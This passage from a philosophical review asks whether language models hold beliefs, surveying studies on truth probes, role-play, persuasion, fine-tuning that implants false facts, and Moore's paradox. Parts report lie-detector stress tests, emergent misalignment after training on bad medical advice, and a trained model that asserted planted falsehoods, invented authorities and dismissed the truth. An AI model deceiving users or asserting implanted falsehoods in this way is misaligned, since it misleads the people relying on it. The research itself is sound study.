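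This would be worrying if people who say that Frodo carried the Ring were only supposing it, but they usually mean that he carried it *in the novel*. That is true, and anyone who doubts it can check the book, so readers can believe it on good evidence without believing in Frodo. Some people may instead be joining in the storyteller's pretence, in which case what they say is literally false, since Frodo never existed.

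*Qiana* (2026), which presents a formal language for reasoning about contexts, makes this second meaning explicit. It uses an operator, "ist", to state that something is true in a given context, such as a story. In the original *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo doesn't check Juliet's pulse. In an invented fan version he does, finds that she is alive, and leaves with her. In simplified notation:

ist(original, not checkPulse(Romeo, Juliet))

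ist(fan version, checkPulse(Romeo, Juliet))

These statements are consistent, and someone can believe both without believing that Romeo existed.

In Ying and colleagues' prompts, the user asks for a fact, so the reply is naturally read as a report about a story. A probe that works on both fiction and fact could therefore still be detecting belief. The scores don't show whether the model keeps the two apart, because each score compares true and false claims of the same kind. A probe could rate "Peter Pan can fly" far below "Paris is the capital of France" and still get a perfect score, as long as it rated "Peter Pan cannot fly" lower still. The hidden states do contain some information specific to fiction. After removing the directions that fiction shared with other subjects, the researchers found four more directions that separated true from false claims about fiction but were close to chance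 on other subjects.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, made the opposite choice about labels. They wanted to study truth in the real world, so they labeled "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as neither true nor false, although it is true in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. In one experiment, they gave models 100 statements from fiction followed by a true statement, and asked whether that last statement was true, false or neither. In another version, the 100 statements used made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

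Across 21 models, the made-up names generally changed the answers more than familiar fiction did. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted, possibly because a model can recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon, while nothing indicates that Norminsk belongs to a story. If so, models keep fiction apart from fact better when they can recognise it as fiction.

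A more direct test would present the same claim both as fiction and as fact. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) describes asking models two questions, "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" Researchers could similarly compare a probe's readings for "In the novel, Frodo carried the Ring" and "In real life, Frodo carried the Ring". A signal of belief should be high for the first and low for the second.

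### Opposite day

A game in which players must say the opposite of what they think is a simple case of pretence. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tried it on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied each question with both answers. They read the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply and fitted a logistic regression probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise its readings over a set of questions, they calculated a margin:

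margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. The margin is positive if factual answers generally score higher than the other answers and negative if they generally score lower.

The researchers then added a short exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and the assistant gives two wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin for new science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 99% to 12%. The probe also reversed in another model, Qwen3 14B.

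People who play this game don't come to believe that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned which answer the model treats as the right one to *give*. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so this is normally the true answer, and fitting a probe only to ordinary questions can't separate being true from being the right answer to give.

Ying and colleagues found a similar weakness when they told Llama to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Their probes for the five kinds of truth did hardly better than chance under this instruction. A probe trained on all their data together did well. However, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies under the dishonest instruction, because the user expected false ones, so the combined probe learned to reverse its output when the prompt asked for falsehoods.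 That may be reasonable in a test of honesty, but it makes the probe less useful for studying belief, because a signal of belief should depend on whether a statement is true, not on what the prompt asks for.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from obedience more directly. They asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the readings for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually preferred the wrong answer in the right brackets. The exception gave reversed readings on several other tests. A probe trained on plain true and false statements, in the style of Marks and Tegmark, scored 0.07, where 1 would mean that it always preferred the correct answer.

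The remedy is to train the probe on examples in which following the instructions means giving a false answer. Lampinen and colleagues retrained their probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the factual answer as factual, so the probe could no longer succeed by detecting which answer the game called for.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

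Lampinen and colleagues then tested the refitted probe on two longer conversations. In one, from an earlier paper, a model talks about its own consciousness. In the other, which a language model wrote for the experiment, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers presented the assistant's lines to it as if they were its own.

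After each conversation, the probe still separated right from wrong answers about general science, but on questions about the conversation's topic the margin became negative. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% with no prior conversation to zero afterwards, and its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36%. On general questions, it was still 95% accurate after either conversation. It is debatable whether "no" is the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience. The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because the right answers there are less ambiguous.

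The role-play didn't change the probe's readings on sound or planets, so its effect was partly contained. But the reading on chakras reversed, which shouldn't have happened if evidence regulated it, because the conversation contained no good evidence about chakras, only assertions, many of them made by the assistant.

The researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies and got similar results. They also used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's reading switched with the side the model was playing. A debater arguing each side in turn might be persuaded by one of the arguments, but she wouldn't normally change her mind every time she changed sides. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge hasn't fundamentally changed. That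 interpretation fits the results well, but it also means that even the refitted probe was measuring something other than stable belief.

Explicit fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations did. In two further prompts, a user asks for a science fiction story and the assistant writes one. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and changed somewhat more after one in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. This suggests that it matters whether the assistant asserts the claims itself or attributes them to a story. The comparison isn't exact, because the stories and conversations also differed in content. Researchers could reduce that difference by rewriting the chakras conversation as a story and asking the same questions after both.

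### Historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked a similar question with characters from the past. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a typical Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One claim Darwin would probably have believed was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. If a probe responds only to whether claims are true, having the model play the character should affect both sets alike.

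They introduced the characters in several ways. Some prompts described the character in detail, while others gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without a name. They also tried light fine-tuning, training the model a little further on 300 replies written in character. Llama identified itself as the character every time with the detailed prompt, 98% of the time after fine-tuning, and about half the time after 32 questions and answers.

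The detailed prompt lowered the probe's scores for nearly everything, including plain truths. At one layer of Llama, the average score fell by 1.88 for false claims that the character would have rejected, but by only 0.91 for those he would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference a protection gap. It shows that the character's opinions affect the scores somewhat, but the prompt didn't move the false claims he would have believed into the range where true statements score.

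Part of the gap after the 32 examples had little to do with the particular character. At the same layer of Llama, the gap was 0.88 with facts about the right person's life, 0.67 with facts about other characters' lives, and about 0.35 with general encyclopedia facts. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that these controls don't reproduce the effect. That slightly overstates the result for Llama, where facts about other characters' lives produced a gap three quarters as large. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a gap in the expected direction.

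For claims that the character believed, light fine-tuning raised the probe's readings by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen, on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

The models' answers supported the same conclusion. The researchers had the assistant assert one of the character's false beliefs, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After light fine-tuning, Llama defended the false claim in only 14% of cases. It defended claims that were true and accepted in the character's era in 65% of cases, so it wasn't giving in to every objection. It often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character.

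The two measures were also weakly related for individual claims. The model defended about 7% of claims whose probe reading was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This suggests that the probe detected something relevant to how readily the model gave up a claim.

### Deeper character training and emergent misalignment

Sturgeon and colleagues also used a more thorough method called Open Character Training. They wrote a short description of each character's voice and worldview, and another model produced replies to match. They trained the original model to prefer these replies to its own out-of-character ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself written in character.

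For comparison, the researchers tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. They trained models on bad medical advice. The trained Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. They then measured the trained model's probe readings for false claims on many subjects, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible.

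The table compares the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of answers to a further question that were consistent with the false claim.

| Training | Rise in the probe's reading | False claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 or 0.20, depending on the layer | 62% | 70% |
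| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rises are on a scale from 0 to 1. For Open Character Training, they are relative to the false claims that the character would have rejected. For emergent misalignment, the rise is for claims about atrocities and the people responsible for them. The results for Qwen were similar but smaller, with corresponding rises of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15, and the models defended 17%, 42% and 43% of the false claims.

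Deeper character training also lowered Llama's readings for truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, relative to truths they would have accepted. The trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. After prompts, examples or light fine-tuning, the readings for the two kinds of truth didn't differ significantly. An actor playing Darwin has no reason to give up what she knows about genetics, so this result looks less like pretence than the others do.

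Readings from before and after heavy training are harder to compare, because the truth direction itself may rotate. In Llama, deeper character training rotated it much further than light fine-tuning did, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model. The new probe might have picked up on differences in topic between a character's beliefs and the claims he rejected. To check this, the researchers removed the direction that best separated the two sets, and 61% of the gap remained, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the result.

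The defence rates after emergent misalignment need more caution, because these models defended false claims at high rates on every subject tested, even simple facts, for which the readings hardly moved. Training had apparently made them more likely to defend claims in general. The readings rose more selectively, and extra training alone doesn't explain the rise. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on an equal number of replies in the character of Ada Lovelace, the readings rose by 0.17 and the model defended only 3% of the character's false beliefs. In the matching test of emergent misalignment, the readings rose by 0.44 and the model defended 46% of the false claims.

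Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that light role-play selects a character the model can already imitate, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's view of the world. If so, training on bad medical advice could change the model's view of historical atrocities. That view would be badly regulated by truth, because bad medical advice is not evidence about atrocities, but it could still be a belief, as the bride's groundless certainty about her wedding day is. A probe reading that changes under a temporary prompt gives more reason to doubt that the probe detects belief at all.

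### Why the studies seem to disagree about role-play

Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play could reverse a truth probe's reading, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts and light fine-tuning barely moved it towards "true". The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Gemma initially answered 99% of the general science questions correctly, but only 86% of those about consciousness and 78% of those about chakras, and the readings reversed on those last two subjects. By contrast, many of the historical characters' errors, such as the belief in the aether, are about settled science.

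Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, provide some support for this explanation. They used a one-line prompt to tell models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then applied truth probes that they had trained on uncontroversial statements with no character assigned. For politically disputed claims, such as the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, the probes' readings slanted towards the character's side.

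Their other measurements suggest how this might happen. In Llama 3.1 8B without a prompt, how far a word lay towards "liberal" had almost no correlation with how far it lay towards "good". Under the liberal prompt, the correlation rose to 0.75. Under the conservative prompt, the further a word lay towards "conservative", the further it tended to lie towards "good", with a correlation of 0.79. A character prompt can therefore change how a model represents the words in a claim, which might change the same probe's reading. Nobody seems to have tested settled and disputed claims under both a character prompt and a long conversation, so the effect of the questions remains uncertain.

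The studies also read the hidden state in different places. Lampinen and colleagues read it at the assistant's answer, where the model may represent whether the answer suits its role. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a claim made by the *user*, which the model need not treat as its own. They report that placing the claims in the assistant's turn made no significant difference, but the analysis they cite compares probes rather than turns.

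Von Klinski and colleagues provide better evidence. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half in character as someone who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could separate these replies by recognising the character prompt, so they also placed both the true and the false reply after the same character prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score of one earlier probe, which relies on asking the model whether it has just lied, then fell from 0.90 to 0.33 (chance is 0.5).

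Their own probe scored 0.98 in both tests. They had trained it on plain statements and on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, much as Lampinen and colleagues had used opposite day. It scored at least 0.90 in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, whose readings reversed after the conversations. So neither using that model nor reading the assistant's own words is enough to produce a reversal. The science fiction stories support this, because Lampinen and colleagues also read the assistant's own words in the answers that followed them and found little change.

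Characters from fiction were the hardest for this probe. In one example, the researchers ask a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* whether British law permits only one political party. "Yes" is false of Britain but close to true of the novel, so the difficulty may arise partly because sentences about fiction can be read as claims about the real world or about the story.

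Sturgeon and colleagues' probe could also make their result look more stable than it is. They trained it on plain statements outside any conversation. When von Klinski and colleagues tested a similar probe on true and false replies after the same character prompt, it scored only 0.61 in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that barely separates true from false in this setting may also miss a real change. Sturgeon and colleagues did test theirs on ordinary statements in a chat format, where it scored 0.92 at their main layer, but that test didn't involve a character.

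The remaining difference is between a character prompt and a conversation. In the chakras conversation, the assistant had already made the claims that the questions were about. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts told the model who it was, and their 32 examples gave details of the character's life without asserting the character's scientific errors. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave longer conversations to future work. The assistant's earlier assertions may well have reversed the readings, especially on questions where the model was initially less sure. To test this, researchers would have to put the same claims to the same model after a character prompt and after a conversation in which it had already defended them.

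### Suppositions and their withdrawal

Supposing something, unlike role-playing, doesn't require adopting a character. A search found no experiment in which researchers tell a model to suppose a claim, read a truth probe, then withdraw the supposition and read the probe again.

The closest result on withdrawal comes from an exchange that Lampinen and colleagues added to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the assistant has been under evaluation and asks it to review what it said, and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The readings for questions about chakras then moved substantially back towards the facts, but the margin didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general science questions got worse, although the model still answered 95% of them correctly.

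This looks like incomplete quarantine, but besides ending the pretence, the final exchange gave the model reasons to reject its earlier claims and a new role as a critic. Either could have changed the readings, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the user had only said that the game was over.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to testing what happens while a supposition is in effect. They put a false statement in a section of the prompt labelled as facts, then asked Qwen3-8B questions that depended on it. When the unmodified model answered as if the statement were true, its answer nearly always cited the prompt as the source. Only 9% of its answers to simple questions used the statement without citing the prompt. A person reasoning from a premise she doesn't accept might also keep pointing out where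 it came from.

They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle layers into the words it makes more likely. The original model read an answer that took the statement for granted, written by a version of the model trained to accept such statements. As it read, they counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens's output. These words appeared much more often than when the prompt contained no such statement. The model could therefore process reasoning based on a claim while its hidden states still represented the claim as false, which is what quarantine requires during a supposition.

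The experiment still doesn't test supposing, because the prompt presented the statement as a fact rather than an assumption, and the researchers never withdrew it. A calibrated truth probe might also measure the degree of confidence in the claim, which counting words related to falsehood doesn't do.

Researchers could fill the gap with existing methods. They could take a probe that stays accurate during opposite day and read it before the user asks the model to suppose a claim, during the supposition, and after the user ends it without offering new evidence. They could then repeat the test in a conversation where the assistant asserts the same claim in character. If the reading returned to its starting point after the supposition but not after the role-play, the assistant's assertions would be the likely cause of the lasting change.

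## Whether a model's answers behave like beliefs under pressure and retraining

Probing a model requires access to its hidden states, but anyone who can talk to a model can argue with it. If its answers express a state that truth regulates, they should change in response to good evidence but not mere insistence. Researchers can also train a model to hold a false opinion, then see whether that opinion behaves like the model's other opinions.

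### Friendship and scepticism as reasons to change an answer

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models into accepting that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They offered no evidence for these claims. Sometimes they appealed to friendship, asking the model to choose between the user and the anonymous texts it had learned from, or argued that a model can't check its training data and so can't be sure of anything. They also used the model's earlier concessions against it, or complained about how it was arguing.

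In autumn 2025, researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. All eight firmly rejected false claims at first but later gave way to appeals to friendship and trust, usually within three to eight turns. In February 2026, the researchers tested eight successors. Some, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but they still gave way to sceptical arguments. Typically, a model conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, applied this concession to the claim under discussion, and then withdrew its answer. The most resistant models held out until the researchers began describing the models' own argumentative habits to them.

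Giving way to friendship is a failure of truth-regulation, because a friendship has no bearing on the shape of the Earth. The sceptical argument does have some bearing on truth, because if a model can't check what it learned, it may have reason to be less sure of all of it. But that is no reason to think that the Earth is flat, since the model would have learned that claim from the same data. So a model that suspends judgement may be overreacting to a relevant consideration, whereas one that asserts that the Earth is flat has gone beyond what the argument supports. Sokol and colleagues count both as giving way and don't report how often each happened. They also count a model as giving way if it did so in any of five runs, so their results show that these lapses are possible but not how common they are.

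The researchers were looking for core beliefs, which is slightly different from looking for truth-regulation. They define a core belief as one that so much else depends on that people keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. Someone who loses a debate about whether she has hands can admit defeat and still believe that she has them. None of the models that gave in conceded the argument while keeping the belief. The study didn't include people, so it's unknown whether they would do better after the same conversation.

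The models may also have been pretending to accept the claim. The researchers told them not to merely entertain it and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model can pretend without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described the Sun circling above like a lamp in a vast room, which sounds more like storytelling than a change of mind.

Some answers give way more easily than others, even when the model seems equally sure of them. In their work on graded stability, Dies and colleagues give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure. They measure the stability of a belief P by taking every other claim x that the model doesn't reject and estimating the probability of P given x:

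γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here t is the lowest probability that the model assigns to anything it believes, according to the probe. If P stayed above t for eight of ten such claims, its stability would be 0.8.

To test whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked each model whether the claims were true and then challenged its answers three times. They measured how much the model's support for its first answer changed, on average, from one round to the next. For example, support that went from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.5 would score 0.2. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36.

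Stability of this kind differs from truth-regulation because, as Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that survived all counterevidence would be highly stable. To tell fragility from a proper response to evidence, researchers would have to vary how relevant and reliable the challenges are.

### Treating invented statements as true

Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or made-up statements before a true one and found that models often withdrew true answers they had given before. They did so even though the added statements were no evidence against those answers. A list of unheard-of cities, for example, doesn't count against the claim that Surat is in India. For cities, the typical model withdrew 51% or 53% of its earlier true answers after made-up statements, depending on how the researchers had made up the names. It withdrew 27% after familiar fiction and 17% after fictional statements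 that are correct within their stories.

The withdrawn answers tended to involve obscure terms, such as "nard", or ambiguous ones, such as "Lima" in the claim that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio. The models' confidence in these answers may have been lower from the start. The models could also answer that a statement was neither true nor false, which counted as a withdrawal. After 100 statements for which that answer was correct, a model might have been more likely to give it again.

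The researchers also ran a version of the test with probes. They refitted each probe with the fictional or made-up statements labelled as true, then checked which real truths it no longer classified as true. These made up fewer than 2% of the truths about cities, 4% of those about medicine and 8% of those about the meanings of words.

The two versions test different things, so the low figures don't establish that a stable belief underlies the model's unstable answers. When the researchers relabelled the statements, they changed the probe but not the model's hidden states. The figures therefore show that a probe can group invented statements with true ones without misclassifying many truths. To find out whether reading invented statements changes what a model represents as true, researchers would have to apply an unchanged probe after the model had processed all 100 of them.

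### One degree of belief behind many answers

The motivational view suggests another test. If a model believes to some degree that a patient is ill, that same degree of belief should explain the probability of illness it states, whether it would order a medical test and which bets it would accept. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models with three kinds of case: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

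For each case, the researchers asked the model for 16 answers, consisting of three probability judgements and 13 decisions. Some of the decisions were equivalent but worded differently. Suppose, for example, that a bet gains two points if a player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise. If p is the probability that the player is the werewolf, the bet is worth taking when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above one third. The researchers also posed the same choice by stating a threshold of 33.3%, or by penalising one kind of error twice as heavily as the other.

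They then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision a, they fitted two constants, α and β:

log[Pr(a = yes) / Pr(a = no)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)]

When β is above zero, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. One test used a model's judgements of probability to infer z and predict its decisions, and another did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of answers in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Wording also affected those models' answers, and they often chose "yes" only at a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, showed almost none of these effects.

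Agreement between the answers doesn't yet show that a single state produced them, because every prompt contained the same information about the patient. A competent model could have worked out each answer separately and still been consistent.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times without committing to a number, then asked for several estimates after each piece of reasoning. The information about the case never changed, but about half of the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Estimates also generally predicted a model's decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces about the same case. So the reasoning seems to leave the model with an opinion that shapes its later answers. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes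 useful to attribute a belief to one run of a model instead of to the model in general.

This is good evidence of something that guides action, but weaker evidence of truth-regulation. Chance, rather than evidence about the patient's kidneys, determined which line of reasoning a model followed. People also reach different estimates when they think about the same case twice, so some variation is compatible with belief. A larger problem, which applies to coherence in general, is that a doctor who only assumed for the sake of argument that a patient was ill could also give 16 consistent answers.

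### Facts implanted by training

Slocum and colleagues, in *Believe It or Not*, trained models to accept falsehoods and tested how closely what the models learned resembled real knowledge. For each falsehood, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, then had another model generate 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the 24 falsehoods was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Others ranged from a plausible news item about Indonesia to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

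The trained models used these falsehoods in tasks that never mentioned them. A model might set the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, or rely on the falsehood when estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Stating the falsehood in the prompt had similar effects on such tasks. To challenge the models, the researchers told each one that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Models that had only read the falsehood in a prompt often abandoned it, while the trained models mostly kept it, except for the most blatant falsehoods, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model that it was true.

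When the researchers told a model to *pretend* that a falsehood was true, it kept up the pretence well on direct questions but much less well once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. This is how quarantine should work, since people can drop a pretence when asked what they really think. The trained models didn't return to an underlying opinion, and may not have had one. That makes pretence a less likely explanation, but a model might not drop a role on request if training had made it permanent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs, like a model's ordinary beliefs, remain open to the suspicion of role-play.

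Some implanted facts also behaved inconsistently. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a different limit. A Llama model still developed emergent misalignment after training on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in a scoring system as compatible with good behaviour.

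Standard truth probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true, as they had falsehoods stated in a prompt. But prompted models often dropped the falsehood when challenged, so evidently a model won't always maintain a claim that a probe classifies as true.

Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to pick out the falsehoods, including the implanted ones. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the sixtieth. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the effects of the training. The probes still picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. The only ones they missed were plausible claims about recent events. They missed all of those set after the model's original training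 data ended and three of the five set before.

Most implanted falsehoods therefore differ from truths somewhere in the hidden states, but this does not have to mean that the model disbelieves them. When the researchers broke one of these probes down into simpler components, some responded to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit the idea that the model represents an implanted fact somewhat like a supposition. Others responded to how normal a text seemed. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected the tone of the documents from which the model learned the falsehood.

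### Whether training gives a model evidence

Training a model on false documents may resemble giving a person misleading evidence, or it may resemble a brain lesion. A model doesn't choose the documents it learns from, and it can't refuse them or check them against anything else, but the resulting change could still be a response to evidence. The woman in the attic didn't choose to hear the drumming, and the football fan saw last night's score while trying to avoid it. It doesn't matter much that the documents were false, either. A prisoner whose guards gave her only forged newspapers would come to believe many falsehoods, but she would still be responding to evidence. The lesion that left Sheryl unable to update her view of the farmers' market, however, changed how her mind worked without giving her any evidence.

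It resembles the prisoner's in one respect. Blatant falsehoods took more documents to implant than plausible ones, and the probability a model assigned to a falsehood before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training worked. We would expect this from Bayes' theorem, since a claim that starts with lower odds needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

But the success of the training depended much less on the quality of the evidence. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, invented ones, or nobody in particular, and the models learned the falsehoods equally well. They note earlier work suggesting that models can learn to trust reliable-looking documents, so the result may not hold everywhere. They also found that, for the more plausible falsehoods, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as using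 many different ones. Someone whose beliefs were regulated by truth would have little reason to become more confident after rereading the same document.

It is also unclear whether training distinguishes fact from fiction. A commenter on *Negation Neglect*, a post about models that fail to learn negations, imagines a novel in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins an Olympic medal. The commenter suggests that a model might learn to report the medal as real if nothing in the training data said it was fictional. This is a conjecture, but it resembles Green and Brock's finding that people's agreement with a story didn't depend on whether they thought it was fiction.

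Sutradhar and Roger got a single model to assert new falsehoods with almost no evidence for them. They trained it on documents about some ten thousand false facts, each time stating the relevant one in a marked section of the prompt. Afterwards, when they put a new falsehood in that section, the model often asserted it as its own knowledge. It did so on 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% before training. In some answers it made up authorities to support the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated. Using their Jacobian lens, they no longer found signs of disbelief in the model's hidden states.

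This state looks like belief on most of the measures researchers use, but a label in the prompt controls it. If the researchers replaced the falsehood with its opposite, the model would presumably assert that instead. The state was also shallower than the one Slocum and colleagues' method produces, because the model gave way more often when users pushed back. Further training that rewarded the model for never mentioning the marked section raised its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this training may have improved the appearance of belief more than belief itself.

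Ordinary training on documents about one falsehood left models less able to tell real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. The model trained on thousands of facts could still mostly tell them apart. Evidence shouldn't have this side effect, because learning that cakes bake at 450°F gives no reason to think Hogwarts is a real school.

Training therefore counts as a response to evidence only in a loose sense, because its effect depends on how plausible a claim is and how widely the documents support it, but hardly at all on who makes the claim. On Helton's account, an implanted fact could still be a belief, provided that the model can revise it using mechanisms it already has. Further training wouldn't show this if training counts as something developers do to the model from outside. The model would have to give up the fact in conversation, in response to good evidence. This complicates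 the robustness results. Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to a debating opponent as a sign of deep belief, which is right when the opponent merely asserts that the fact is false. But if the model resisted conclusive evidence, that would be a sign that truth does not regulate the model's state.

### Moore's paradox

All the behavioural tests rely on what models say, so it matters whether a model's assertions are connected to belief. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is odd in the same way as "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining". This oddness is known as Moore's paradox. G. E. Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. Someone who only reads the words from a worksheet doesn't present herself as believing them, so the oddness disappears.

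Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind, spoken by a character called Robin. Like people in earlier studies, the models generally judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentences 53 percentage points more often if they reasoned before answering and 40 points more often if they didn't. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models were therefore responding to how Robin was using the words as well as to the words themselves.

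The researchers then asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin's state of mind. They described 12 situations s that she might be in and asked how likely she was to say each of four sentences u in each one, which gave S(u | s). Separately, they asked how likely each situation was, given what she had said, which gave L(s | u). A listener who works out what a speaker has in mind by considering when she would say such a thing should follow the rule

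L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

where P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand. If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out.

As speakers, most models followed the norm of asserting only what one believes, even against the evidence. In one situation, Robin has engineering reports showing that a glass skywalk is safe, but she can't make herself believe it. The models predicted that she would say it is *not* safe, and most ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that". As listeners, the same models took that sentence as a sign that she was in this situation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first, and they then kept between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning often cited rules about assertion, and for Claude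 Haiku and the Qwen models it mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

The mismatch doesn't fully establish this. A listener who hears something very odd has to look for the least odd explanation, and some philosophers think the sentence makes sense in cases like the skywalk. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. All the questions were about Robin, and a model could understand exactly what an assertion commits her to while itself asserting things it doesn't believe, as liars do.

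## Whether following evidence is enough for a language model to believe

Philosophers would disagree about whether a language model believed that the bridge was closed even if it got the best possible result on the bridge test. In that case, the probe's reading for "The bridge is closed" would rise after a reliable witness's report, stay the same after a coin toss, and return to its starting point when a supposition ended. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes of this kind to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Some sceptics doubt that training to predict text can produce beliefs at all, and others think that a believer must be answerable to a norm. Even people who accept that there is a belief may disagree about whether it belongs to the model, the character it plays or a single conversation.

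### Predicting words and tracking truth

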